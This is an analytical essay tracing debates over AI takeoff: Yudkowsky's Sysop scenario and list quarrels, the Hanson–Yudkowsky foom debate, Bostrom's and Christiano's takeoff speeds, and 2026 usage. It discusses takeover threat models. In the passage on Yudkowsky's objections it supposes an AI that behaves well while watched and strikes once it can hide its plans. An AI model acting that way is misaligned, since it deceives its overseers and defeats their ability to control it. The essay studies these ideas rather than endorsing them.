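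The rules would forbid killing, taking more than one's share, and uploading or upgrading people against their will. Otherwise the Sysop would do what people asked, including making them superintelligent. Yudkowsky called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". Communities that wanted their own rules could have "Sysop skins", virtual operating systems that ran on top of the real one. The underlying system would still step in if anyone tried to create a sentient being and abuse it. Yudkowsky doubted that the future would contain skins, because they didn't seem strange enough. He also admitted that the error message sounded "like a child's fantasy".

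Equal shares cause a problem that the engineer Eric Drexler had raised in *Engines of Creation*: people with such technology could reproduce extremely fast. An upload who doubled every second would have more than eight billion copies after 33 seconds. If the Sysop divided the Solar System again for each newcomer, the fastest copiers would end up with nearly all of it. Yudkowsky had conceded in September 2000 that sped-up minds might use up the Solar System's resources "within the first few hours". In 2001 he suggested dividing the matter only once, among the people alive at the Singularity. Anyone who then wanted to create a new citizen would have to give that citizen a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power from their own share, so reckless copiers would use up only what belonged to them.

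### Two arguments from Greg Egan's *Diaspora*

Yudkowsky based his case for a Sysop on Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora*. In the novel, most humans are software and live in communities called polises, each a computer with a vast population. The polises live in peace without a common ruler. Yudkowsky admired the book but thought Egan hadn't addressed why the peace lasted.

Yudkowsky first imagined that every seed AI becomes the operating system of its own polis when it passes human level, so that people can choose whichever version of Friendliness they prefer. Most of these AIs are good and a few shut themselves away, but eventually one is an aggressor and devours everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. He compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades appears.

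He gave no probabilities, so the table illustrates his argument with invented ones. It shows the chance that a group of AIs would include no aggressor if each had the same independent probability of being one.

| Number of AIs | 5% chance each | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Almost never | 0.7% | 61% |

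Real AIs would probably not be independent, because their builders would copy one another's methods. Suppose the builders all share a theory of Friendliness that has an 80% chance of being sound and producing no aggressors. If the theory is flawed, each AI has a 25% chance of being an aggressor. Any one AI still has a 5% chance of being an aggressor, but the chance that fifty AIs include none is about 80%, compared with 8% if they were independent. The first AIs might also prevent people from building more, so the total might never reach fifty.

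Dependence weakens the argument but does not reverse it. If one aggressor is enough to destroy everybody, fifty AIs can never be safer than one of them alone. In the same example, a lone Sysop would be an aggressor 5% of the time, while a group of fifty would contain at least one aggressor 20% of the time.

The assumption that one aggressor is enough to cause a catastrophe matters much more. If the AIs were about equally powerful and the good ones could join forces, a catastrophe might require a majority of aggressors. With fifty independent AIs, each with a 5% chance of being an aggressor, that would almost never happen, and a single Sysop would be riskier.

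Yudkowsky became less confident that offence would win. In March 2000 he called it "extraordinarily unlikely" that defence would have an absolute advantage, "given the historical trend". A year later he wrote that it could go either way, though he still pointed out that no existing shield would withstand a direct hit by a nuclear weapon. The nuclear example supports him only in part. Rival powers have had these weapons for decades without using them on each other, at least partly because they expected retaliation. When a list member called sayke suggested mutually assured destruction as an alternative to the Sysop, Yudkowsky replied that it would not work for nanotechnology or for superintelligent minds, but did not explain why. Encryption is an example that favours defence. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work for an attacker who has to try every key, but adds almost no work for the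 defender.

Yudkowsky's second argument covers the case where defence beats offence. If nobody can break into a polis, nobody can rescue the people inside, and its rulers could create and torture trillions of victims. He called such a place a "hell polis". Together, the two arguments imply that people are in danger whether defences are too weak to stop an aggressor or strong enough to protect a torturer. A Sysop would avoid both problems, provided it was in control before anyone built an impregnable polis.

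The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases. For example, defences might stop any single attacker but not a large coalition, which could then break into a hell polis. The second argument also requires extensive surveillance. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to maintain an unobtrusive presence even among people who had stayed on Earth to avoid advanced technology, partly so that nobody could create "a tormentable AI on their home computer".

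### The first quarrel, in 2000

The earliest known dated use of "Sysop" in this sense is from 12 March 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000) wrote of a "Sysop Mind" and a "Sysop API" in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, on the Extropians list. He may have used the word before, because he was trying to reopen a long exchange with a member called den Otter that had stopped a few months earlier.

Den Otter wanted to upload himself with a group of others and saw superhuman AI as a last resort. On 13 March he objected that the Sysop could decide at any time that it had better things to do than look after people. He added that a design flaw or a glitch might turn it into almost anything, and asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" He also asked how the list would react if a government proposed chip implants to monitor and correct everyone's behaviour. He guessed that most members would be outraged, and he could not see why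 the Sysop's greater intelligence made the same arrangement acceptable. He would support, at most, a temporary Sysop that brought everyone to roughly the same level and then shut itself down.

Yudkowsky answered the same day that the chips would be unacceptable because they would be run by humans, who have a terrible record with that sort of power. He had considered giving the programmers an override, but thought the anxiety it caused would do more harm than leaving it out. If the Sysop did not turn on people in the first few hours, he wrote, "you're safe forever". He gave no reason why every serious flaw would show itself so soon. In the same message he called the motivations of advanced AIs "a coinflip", so he was not claiming the plan was safe.

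Yudkowsky argued that den Otter would need a Sysop anyway. If a thousand people uploaded at once, they could either fight until one owned the Solar System or agree to a peace treaty. None would trust a human judge to enforce the treaty, so they would have to build a machine to do it. On 14 March he added that each of the thousand would have a 0.1% chance of winning the fight, while a trusted Sysop "maybe" had a 30% chance of working.

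The 0.1% follows from the assumption that a thousand equal rivals fight until one is left. The 30% is a guess, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the Sysop would still be the better bet. The comparison leaves out every outcome in which the thousand neither fight to the end nor submit to a Sysop. If they had a 40% chance of keeping the peace by themselves, for example, the Sysop would be the worse bet by his own figures.

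Den Otter eventually agreed that building a Sysop made sense "as a last desperate effort of a dying race" if nanotechnology was easy and soon became uncontrollable, and if AI was much easier than human upgrading. On 26 March Yudkowsky replied that he thought this was the situation. The two men now disagreed mainly about which technology would arrive first. *The Plan to Singularity* explains why Yudkowsky cared so much about the order. He considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he defined success as at least one transhuman "with enough power to prevent catastrophe".

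When the subject came up again in September, Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, mocked the idea of escaping a death by a thousand cuts only to "vanish in the maw of the Behemoth". Among other technical questions, he asked how a single mind could settle events light-hours apart. A signal takes about four hours to get from Earth to Neptune, so the local part of a Sysop would often have to act before it could consult the rest. Yudkowsky did not expect the parts to disagree, any more than he expected them to "come up with different laws of arithmetic". But unlike arithmetic, deciding whether an action is an attack requires judgement, and two parts with the same goals but different information could disagree about it.

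Alex Bokov proposed a human alternative called the Earthweb, after a novel by Marc Stiegler, which would combine people's judgement through markets and reputations. Yudkowsky (2000) accepted that such a network could think faster than a person and know far more, but objected that each thought would still have to fit inside one human mind. Bokov replied that the Earthweb didn't have to be as clever as a superintelligence, only clever enough to prevent a technological disaster. He argued that if software controlled all nanotechnology, it could enforce humanity's consensus just as well as an AI's will.

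On 19 September Yudkowsky predicted that the first Earthweb would consist of "six billion people shouting their prejudices at top volume". He would not trust even a benevolent group of humans with control over matter. He also thought human programmers could not make the software secure: "The first woodpecker that came along would wind up with root permissions." (Root permissions give full control of a Unix computer.) The security argument is a strong objection to the software, but it does little to show that a Sysop would be friendlier than the Earthweb. Yudkowsky supported that claim mainly by saying that a well-built Sysop would be too smart to make certain mistakes.

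### Liberty and permanence

Yudkowsky tried to answer the list's libertarians on their own terms with what he called his "Standing Challenge". He asked people to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would not allow. Justin Corwin responded in March 2001 that he wanted to run a game theory experiment, simulating some minds of roughly human intelligence, most of which would suffer, and then deleting them. Yudkowsky replied that Corwin would have to run a coarser simulation that contained no actual citizens.

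Corwin also asked why he couldn't leave. Yudkowsky replied that any starship would be made of matter from the Solar System, all of which would be "SysopMatter", and that its tools would produce more SysopMatter at the destination. He said the traveller would not notice unless he tried to hurt somebody. Corwin had found something the Sysop would forbid, but Yudkowsky denied that people should be able to do it. Because the challenge included the word "should", any answer to it would lead to an argument about ethics.

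Jim Fehlinger was more worried about how the Sysop would hold up over time. In his post of 15 March, he pointed out that it would have to outthink every possible alliance of its clients. As they grew, it would have to keep improving itself, perhaps forever, and it might change in some unforeseen way. He asked whether the clients could unanimously decide to leave it behind. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the program would force the AI to go on being a Sysop, and that if the arrangement stopped serving people, the AI would notice and give it up. But this relies on the AI's judgement, which Fehlinger thought might go wrong.

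On 3 August, Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, asked the list what stable state there could be other than a Sysop or total death. Sandberg replied that "stable states are dead states". He preferred a society in which disasters happen and countermeasures keep emerging, though he admitted this was messy and hard to analyse. He compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who fails because no ruler can accurately know what everyone wants. A Sysop would have to process about as much information as the whole of society, and grow whenever society did. Either it would limit growth or people would live inside a system that spent most of its resources monitoring itself.

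The most important part of the Sysop's work, such as recognising a new kind of weapon or deciding whether a simulated mind can suffer, requires understanding, so Sandberg's objection applies to it. Yudkowsky's laser example makes the Sysop sound more like an operating system, which can control millions of processes with little computation because it checks their requests against a list of permissions without understanding them.

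Sandberg also questioned the two assumptions behind the idea, that certain technologies would be instantly and thoroughly devastating and that the only remedy was to keep them in as few hands as possible. Atkins replied that the scenario would happen only if a Friendly AI decided it was best, and that the AI could reverse that decision later.

### A prediction or a plan?

Atkins was repeating the main defence in the 2001 document. There Yudkowsky insisted that a Friendly AI would want a Sysop only as a means, because of what it predicted would happen with and without one, and not because programmers had built the Sysop in as a value. If someone proved that neither the aggressor nor the hell polis was a real danger, or that a Sysop would not help, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. He applied the same reasoning to his opponents' claims. If a Friendly AI discovered that no single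 entity can be trusted with power, or that the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the suffering in hell polises, it would set up several independent civilisations.

This is a good answer to the charge that he wanted to program a ruler, but it gives humans no more control, since the AI would weigh the evidence and nobody could overrule it.

It was also a change of position. In March 2000, Yudkowsky had advised den Otter "to support the creation of a Sysop Mind" and considered a seed AI "with Sysop instructions" realistic before 2015. That September, he told Leitl that the best he could attempt was to build a Sysop instructed to be friendly and preserve individual rights. So members who treated the Sysop as a plan in 2000 had understood him correctly.

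The name made the misunderstandings worse. The Australian writer Damien Broderick suggested alternatives including Prefect, Monitor, Custodian, Protector and Steward, and remarked that the idea was "rather offensive" whatever people called it. In a reply that he forwarded from the SL4 list on 6 December 2001, Yudkowsky rejected all of them except possibly Protector, because they implied human political or moral authority. He saw some merit in Gordon Worley's variant, the Unix Scenario, in which the process with root permissions is not conscious. He thought people would find this version less frightening, because they feel safer with physical rules than with minds, but he considered it less plausible. He called the Sysop "a *prediction*, not a *decision*," and thought discussing it was useful only because it showed that the dangers after the Singularity had at least one known solution.

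Yudkowsky gave up the scenario the same day, in a reply to Robert Bradbury, who had described a future in which people depend on "overlord(s)" to grant them favours. Yudkowsky wrote, in capital letters, that the Sysop Scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI, and called it one possible outcome under certain assumptions. He had found that he could not explain it to "a substantial minority of human beings, including Extropian Elders". He believed that some part of the brain keeps seeing any powerful mind as a tribal chief. He ended, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked. Leave the Singularity blank."

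His diagnosis fits Bradbury's remark quite well. It doesn't fit the objections from Fehlinger, who worried about unforeseen changes over an unlimited time, or Sandberg, who worried about information, because neither depends on the Sysop having a chief's motives. Yudkowsky withdrew the scenario because people misunderstood it, and he never conceded that these critics had refuted it.

The argument went on without him, and the next day Jeff Bone wrote on SL4 that safety always comes at the expense of liberty, citing the new restrictions after the 11 September attacks. Atkins had said that preventing even 10% of bad things would be worthwhile. Bone answered that "safe" is a subjective judgement and that people might never agree on what a perfect universe would be. He nevertheless called the institute's project "the best shot we've got today".

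### What came after the Sysop

Yudkowsky stopped promoting the Sysop but continued to defend the idea of a single AI. In May 2004, Mark Waser argued on SL4 that a single AI would be a single point of failure. He imagined four Friendly AIs, one of which changes its own goals in a way that later turns out to be catastrophic. The other three, which have not made the change, outvote it. If each had an independent 5% chance of making such a mistake, the chance of two or more making it would be about 1.4%.

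Yudkowsky replied with a story about messengers. Suppose a runner has three vital organs, and each has a 10% chance of failing. One runner delivers the message 73% of the time, and at least one of two runners delivers it 93% of the time. If the two merged into one runner with a spare of every organ, the message would arrive 97% of the time. (The percentages are illustrative; he gave only the formula.) He argued that humans send several messengers because people cannot merge, but AIs could. He added that a group of AIs would not protect people unless its members already valued people. One AI that wanted only paperclips and another that wanted only staples might divide the Solar System fairly and leave humanity with nothing.

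The second point is stronger. The merged runner does better because its spare organs fail independently, but a change to an AI's goals could affect every part of it at once. Waser had anticipated this and said that a single AI with enough internal barriers to prevent it should count as several AIs.

In the same year Yudkowsky published a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. This process would run first and could then replace itself with something else. Unlike the Sysop Scenario, which was a guess about what a Friendly AI would choose, the proposal was a method for choosing. It left the outcome open, as he had recommended in 2001, but people would still have to trust one very powerful AI to carry out the method.

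Bostrom's older and broader term, "singleton", outlasted "Sysop". In a 2006 essay, he wrote that a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Every Sysop would therefore be a singleton, but a singleton need not be an AI or benevolent.

The closest successor is the "AI Nanny" that Goertzel proposed in 2012. It would be only somewhat more intelligent than humans and would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to keep people from developing dangerous technologies. It was meant to delay the Singularity until people understood it better. It would be strongly inhibited from rapidly raising its own intelligence, and it would have to hand over control within 200 years. Den Otter had asked for a temporary Sysop twelve years earlier. But the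 time limit does not solve Fehlinger's problem, because people would still have to trust the Nanny to step down.

Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes him as a former evangelist for AI who changed his mind "very radically", and reports that he recently debated the future of AI online with Sandberg and Max More. An unsigned blog summary, *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, describes a talk he gave to five people around 2001 and accuses him of being as absolutist now, in wanting no machine at all, as he was then, in wanting one machine to control everything. It was written more than twenty years after the talk, so it is weak evidence of what he said. Both positions assume that a single unfriendly superintelligence would be enough to destroy everyone. In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped to build a Friendly one first,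 but he no longer thinks anyone knows how.

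## How did the vocabulary change after 2008?

After 2008, "hard takeoff" lost ground to newer terms, most of which came out of arguments about how an AI would get from human level to superintelligence. The first was "foom", which imitates the sound of an explosion. It spread through a late 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, the blog they both wrote for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In its foreword, "foom" means that generally intelligent AIs improve their own capabilities very quickly. The word therefore includes a cause, self-improvement, that Vinge's "hard takeoff" left out.

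### Hanson's case against foom

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter most industries at once and "take over the world". Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that tools often improve one another, but that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

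The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on this plan. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

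Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If that is also true of AI, a project that works in secret gives up its main source of progress.

In *Economics of the Singularity*, which IEEE Spectrum published in June 2008, Hanson noted that the human economy had doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. He thought another transition of the same kind could cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. He expected the first human-like machines to be emulations, or software copies of scanned human brains. He also expected many owners and traders to share the gains.

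Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's method, arguing that anyone can invent an abstraction such as "recursion" and fit it to a handful of past events. He wanted to take concepts already tested on many ordinary cases, such as those from the economics of growth and innovation, and apply them to the distant future. This is a sensible precaution against clever stories, but those concepts have only been tested on economies where humans did the research.

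### Yudkowsky's case for foom

Yudkowsky argued that the loop in Engelbart's case had been too weak. The tools helped the engineers with part of their work, but their brains stayed the same. He compared this to an investor who spends the interest from a bond and so receives the same sum every year. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking is more like an investor who reinvests the interest and earns compound returns.

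He still thought, as he had in 1998, that such a loop would either peter out or run away. Growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He wrote that Moore's law was exponential with human researchers, and that "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once the improving computers did the research.

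Growth can look exponential at first even when it isn't exactly so. Suppose an AI's ability starts at 1 and grows each year at a rate equal to its current ability raised to some power. If the power is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1 it is slower than exponential, and above 1 it reaches infinity in a finite time. With powers of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, the AI's ability after one year is 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9, so the three systems would be hard to tell apart for a year or more. After five years it is 58, 148 and 1,024, and only the last system reaches infinity, at the end of the tenth year.

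Yudkowsky accepted that nobody could calculate the path of a takeoff in advance, and made only the qualitative prediction "AI go FOOM". Besides recursion, his reasons included cascades, in which one improvement makes several more possible. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans developed science and cities. He thought this weakly suggested that general intelligence has a threshold, and that a mind becomes far more powerful once the last part is in place.

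He had separate reasons to expect one project to pull ahead. If AI projects used very different designs, an improvement to one might be useless to the others. And an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the Internet could then keep its rivals from using that computing power, whereas a good lawnmower design does not stop other firms from making lawnmowers.

### What would have counted as evidence?

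Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if early wins make later wins easier. It shrinks if firms need one another's products, share standards or leak information. He thought no single group had taken everything in the farming and industrial transitions because information had leaked much more than in the earliest transitions. After Hanson reworded a sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input.

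Because they shared this list, some evidence should have changed both men's views. If laboratories regularly reproduced one another's advances within months, a runaway by one project would be less likely on either man's account. If one insight put a laboratory years ahead and nobody could copy it, Hanson's analogy with farming and industry would be much weaker.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which past events were relevant. Hanson wanted a case in which a small team had suddenly gained great power by using its tools to improve those tools, and he could not recall one. Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two times he thought a "world takeover" had succeeded, which were the origin of life and the arrival of human brains. He expressly left out farming and industry. He also thought past rates of improvement were informative. Roughly constant natural selection had produced steady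 or accelerating gains in hominid brains, which he took as a sign that returns on intelligence do not fall steeply. Each man dismissed the cases the other thought most important, and the debate ended without agreement. They debated again in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street.

### Bostrom's three speeds

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience and classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Vinge's soft takeoff of a few years is moderate under this scheme. A takeoff of three weeks would fall between fast and moderate.

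He gave the speed a formula. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, states it as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The AI itself begins to supply most of the effort at a point Bostrom called the crossover. From then on, a smarter AI supplies more effort and so improves faster. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises exactly in step with intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear.

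Bostrom expected the effort to increase during a takeoff and thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He therefore considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely, but did not rule out a slow one. Because the formula is true by definition, his conclusion depends entirely on these estimates.

The reading-group guide calls the approach to the crossover the most controversial part of the argument, and illustrates it with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google works on the next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. A project has to supply most of what it needs before the self-improvement loop matters much, and few projects come close to doing so.

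Bostrom had suggested that recalcitrance might be very low because a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole Internet. A commenter on the guide asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have done so before reaching human level. Later events supported the objection. Developers trained large language models on much of the public Internet long before the models could do a researcher's job, so the models had already benefited from that reading.

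### Who gets ahead, and by how much?

Bostrom discussed the winner's lead in a separate chapter, under the name "decisive strategic advantage". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. According to the entry, what is sufficient depends on the situation, since a technology that could have been used to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The term applies whether or not the holder uses the advantage, but using it may result in a singleton.

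*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened a discussion of how large the lead would have to be. One claim was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The commenter diegocaleiro called this too strict, because the team would not need most of the economy if it could steal, or control a well-chosen part such as the armed forces. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that a dominant firm was more likely to have its own assets confiscated than to start stealing without serious consequences.

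Christiano did worry about one scenario, in which AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world and a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most people by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The speed of takeoff changes the value of a head start. If capability doubles once a year, a project with a one-year lead is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the project 4,096 times as capable. But a lead of years can be decisive even if AI does not advance suddenly within days. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that a lead of one to three years could give a state as great a military advantage as the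 American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He was writing about rival countries, whereas the 2008 debate had been about a single project against everyone else.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

In 2018 Christiano, then at OpenAI, published *Takeoff Speeds*. It measured takeoff by the growth of the world economy instead of by elapsed time. He predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling begins, because otherwise any four years that included the one-year doubling would count, and every takeoff would qualify as slow.

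World output now grows roughly 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In the quickest case that meets the definition of a "slow" takeoff, output doubles over four years and doubles again in the fifth, so the world economy grows fourfold in five years. At the present rate, that would take about fifty years. On Bostrom's timescales, this case would probably count as a moderate takeoff.

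Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a superintelligence would have nearly as much impact. He therefore expected developers to have an AI that was mediocre at improving itself before they had one that was great at it, and he expected the economy to be growing unusually fast by then. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

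To explain why human intelligence had not developed this way, he argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring a large gain that nothing had previously rewarded. AI companies do want useful systems, so they would take such gains as soon as they found them. Alexander compared the chimpanzee to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar once it set one up, but few companies leave such an obvious gap for years.

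A slow takeoff can also reach superintelligence sooner than a fast one, because useful early AI brings in money and helps with research. Suppose the remaining work would take human researchers 30 years. If AI gives no help until the work is done, superintelligence arrives in year 30. If AI doubles the pace of research every five years, it arrives in about year 12. Superintelligence then comes earlier, even though more time passes between the first visible changes and its arrival.

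Yudkowsky objected to this comparison in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on the essay, arguing that superintelligence does not become reachable at the same date in both worlds. The example above assumes that 30 years of human work remain in either case. But if a sudden takeoff is possible because only one insight is missing, that insight might come next year.

### What if the economy gives no warning?

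Yudkowsky's more serious objection was that economic output is a poor way to detect a takeoff. In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The machines might then transform the Solar System in days, which would count as the first one-year doubling of output, with no four-year doubling before it.

He gave several reasons why capable AI might have little effect on output. An AI could cut the time needed to design a vaccine from a day to an hour, but regulators would still take months to approve it. An AI that could drive safely would have to wait for permission to use the roads. An AI that wanted to act against its operators would behave well as long as it expected to be caught. It would wait if it could conceal 95% of its plans but might strike if it could conceal all of them, even though the technical difference would be small.

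He also argued that an invention with 95% of the necessary ideas has far less than 95% of the effect. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but it was producing far less energy. He could think of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions. He agreed that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement, but said that "before" might mean five days rather than five years.

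Alexander found the last point less convincing. Software that helps programmers already contributes a little to AI research, so he saw no reason to expect a long stretch in which better AI brings no extra help, followed by a leap to superintelligence. In his view, anyone who predicts this needs specific evidence. But he described how smooth progress could still look sudden. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, somebody would publish a minor paper when it went from 5 to 15, but society would change completely when it went from 66 to 200.

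Alexander concluded that Christiano made the stronger case overall, although Yudkowsky had moved some readers toward his view. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling fell by about 4% after the debate, to 69%. The two men had trouble finding a disagreement they could test, since Yudkowsky also expected ordinary trends to continue until the catastrophe. They eventually bet on when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but even a clear result would be weak evidence about the last few days of a takeoff.

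Other researchers avoided part of the problem by measuring two speeds. The slides titled *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI itself improves around human level) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effect on the world increases). Yudkowsky's scenario has a very fast capabilities takeoff and no visible impact until it is too late to respond. Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and at most another year to become significantly superhuman. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reports that Davidson thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer for this. He compares it with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

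### Smooth, sharp and other repairs

By 2024 some people who used the term "slow takeoff" were complaining about it. A LessWrong post called *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argued that policymakers would predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI was far away. The post proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and also accepted the older terms "soft" and "hard". It described "continuous" and "discontinuous" as accurate but too long to catch on.

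Replies to the post raised distinctions that no single pair of words could capture. One commenter pointed out that a takeoff can be both smooth and short, for example if superintelligence needs only slightly more computing power than the first AI that transforms the economy. Others cared most about whether one company would hold the power or many would share it. Several preferred to replace the labels with "a days-long takeoff" or "a years-long takeoff", which specifies the duration, provided people also say when the takeoff begins and ends. One suggestion was to count from when senior officials realize what is coming until AI systems could together take over the world, because governments could act in between.

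"Discontinuous" remained the more exact word for a break in a trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth, would cause such a break or follow one. It finds that large technological discontinuities are rare in general, but it excludes the first appearance of a new kind of thing, since every technology has one. Yudkowsky's examples of flying machines and nuclear bombs are mostly such first appearances, so the low rate is not direct evidence against his view.

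In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added the term "sharp left turn". It describes an AI's abilities suddenly extending to many new areas where the training that made it behave well no longer works.

### Usage in 2026

By 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was using the term "slow takeoff" to argue that it would be safest to develop AGI soon and have the takeoff go slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an attempt by outsiders to make the strongest version of that argument, adds "continuous" because its authors think this is probably what he means by "slow".

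Companies now apply "recursive self-improvement" to work that people still direct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and added that "people still set our research priorities". This resembles Engelbart's idea of a team using tools to build better tools, although the tools now do far more of the thinking. The stricter meaning still appears in forecasts. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given odds on an AI building its successor with no human involvement.

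Researchers use "intelligence explosion" for a process too fast for institutions to keep up with, though not necessarily one that takes only days. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges society would have to meet, including the rights of digital beings and the division of resources beyond Earth. It warns that there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Such a list is useful only if the explosion leaves governments enough time to act, whereas in Yudkowsky's 2001 scenario the Transition Guide did nearly everything.

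The American government writes "Super Intelligence" as two words and uses it more loosely still. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all ways to supervise existing companies. A few days earlier, as Axios reported, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese statement, as reported by The Express Tribune, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In this official usage, "Super Intelligence" seems to mean little more than very advanced AI, and a company could sign the accord without having anything Bostrom would call a superintelligence.

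The table shows how each newer term relates to the five ideas that people had combined in "hard takeoff". "Yes" means the idea is part of the term's usual meaning, "no" means the term excludes it, and "open" means it could be true or false.

| Term | Short transition | Break in the trend | One project far ahead | Driven by self-improvement | Little warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foom (2008 debate) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
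| Fast takeoff (Bostrom) | Yes, days at most | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | Open | Open | Yes | Open | Open |
| Slow takeoff (Christiano) | Open, but at least several years of rapid growth | No | Open | Open | No |
| Smooth takeoff | Open | No | Open | Open | Open |
| Sharp or discontinuous takeoff | Open | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| Sharp left turn (Soares) | Open | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
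| Intelligence explosion (Forethought) | Yes, by the standards of institutions | Open | Open | Yes | Open |
| Recursive self-improvement (AI companies, 2026) | Open | Open | Open | Yes, with people still involved | Open |
| Super Intelligence (US government, 2026) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

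## Does AI progress to 2026 look like a hard takeoff?

AI progress up to November 2026 has been fast, and by some measures it is accelerating, but it does not fit the early definition of a hard takeoff because no system has gone from human level to superintelligence in days. The evidence differs a lot between the five ideas in the phrase, and the evidence for self-improvement became much stronger during 2026.

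### Years of fairly steady progress

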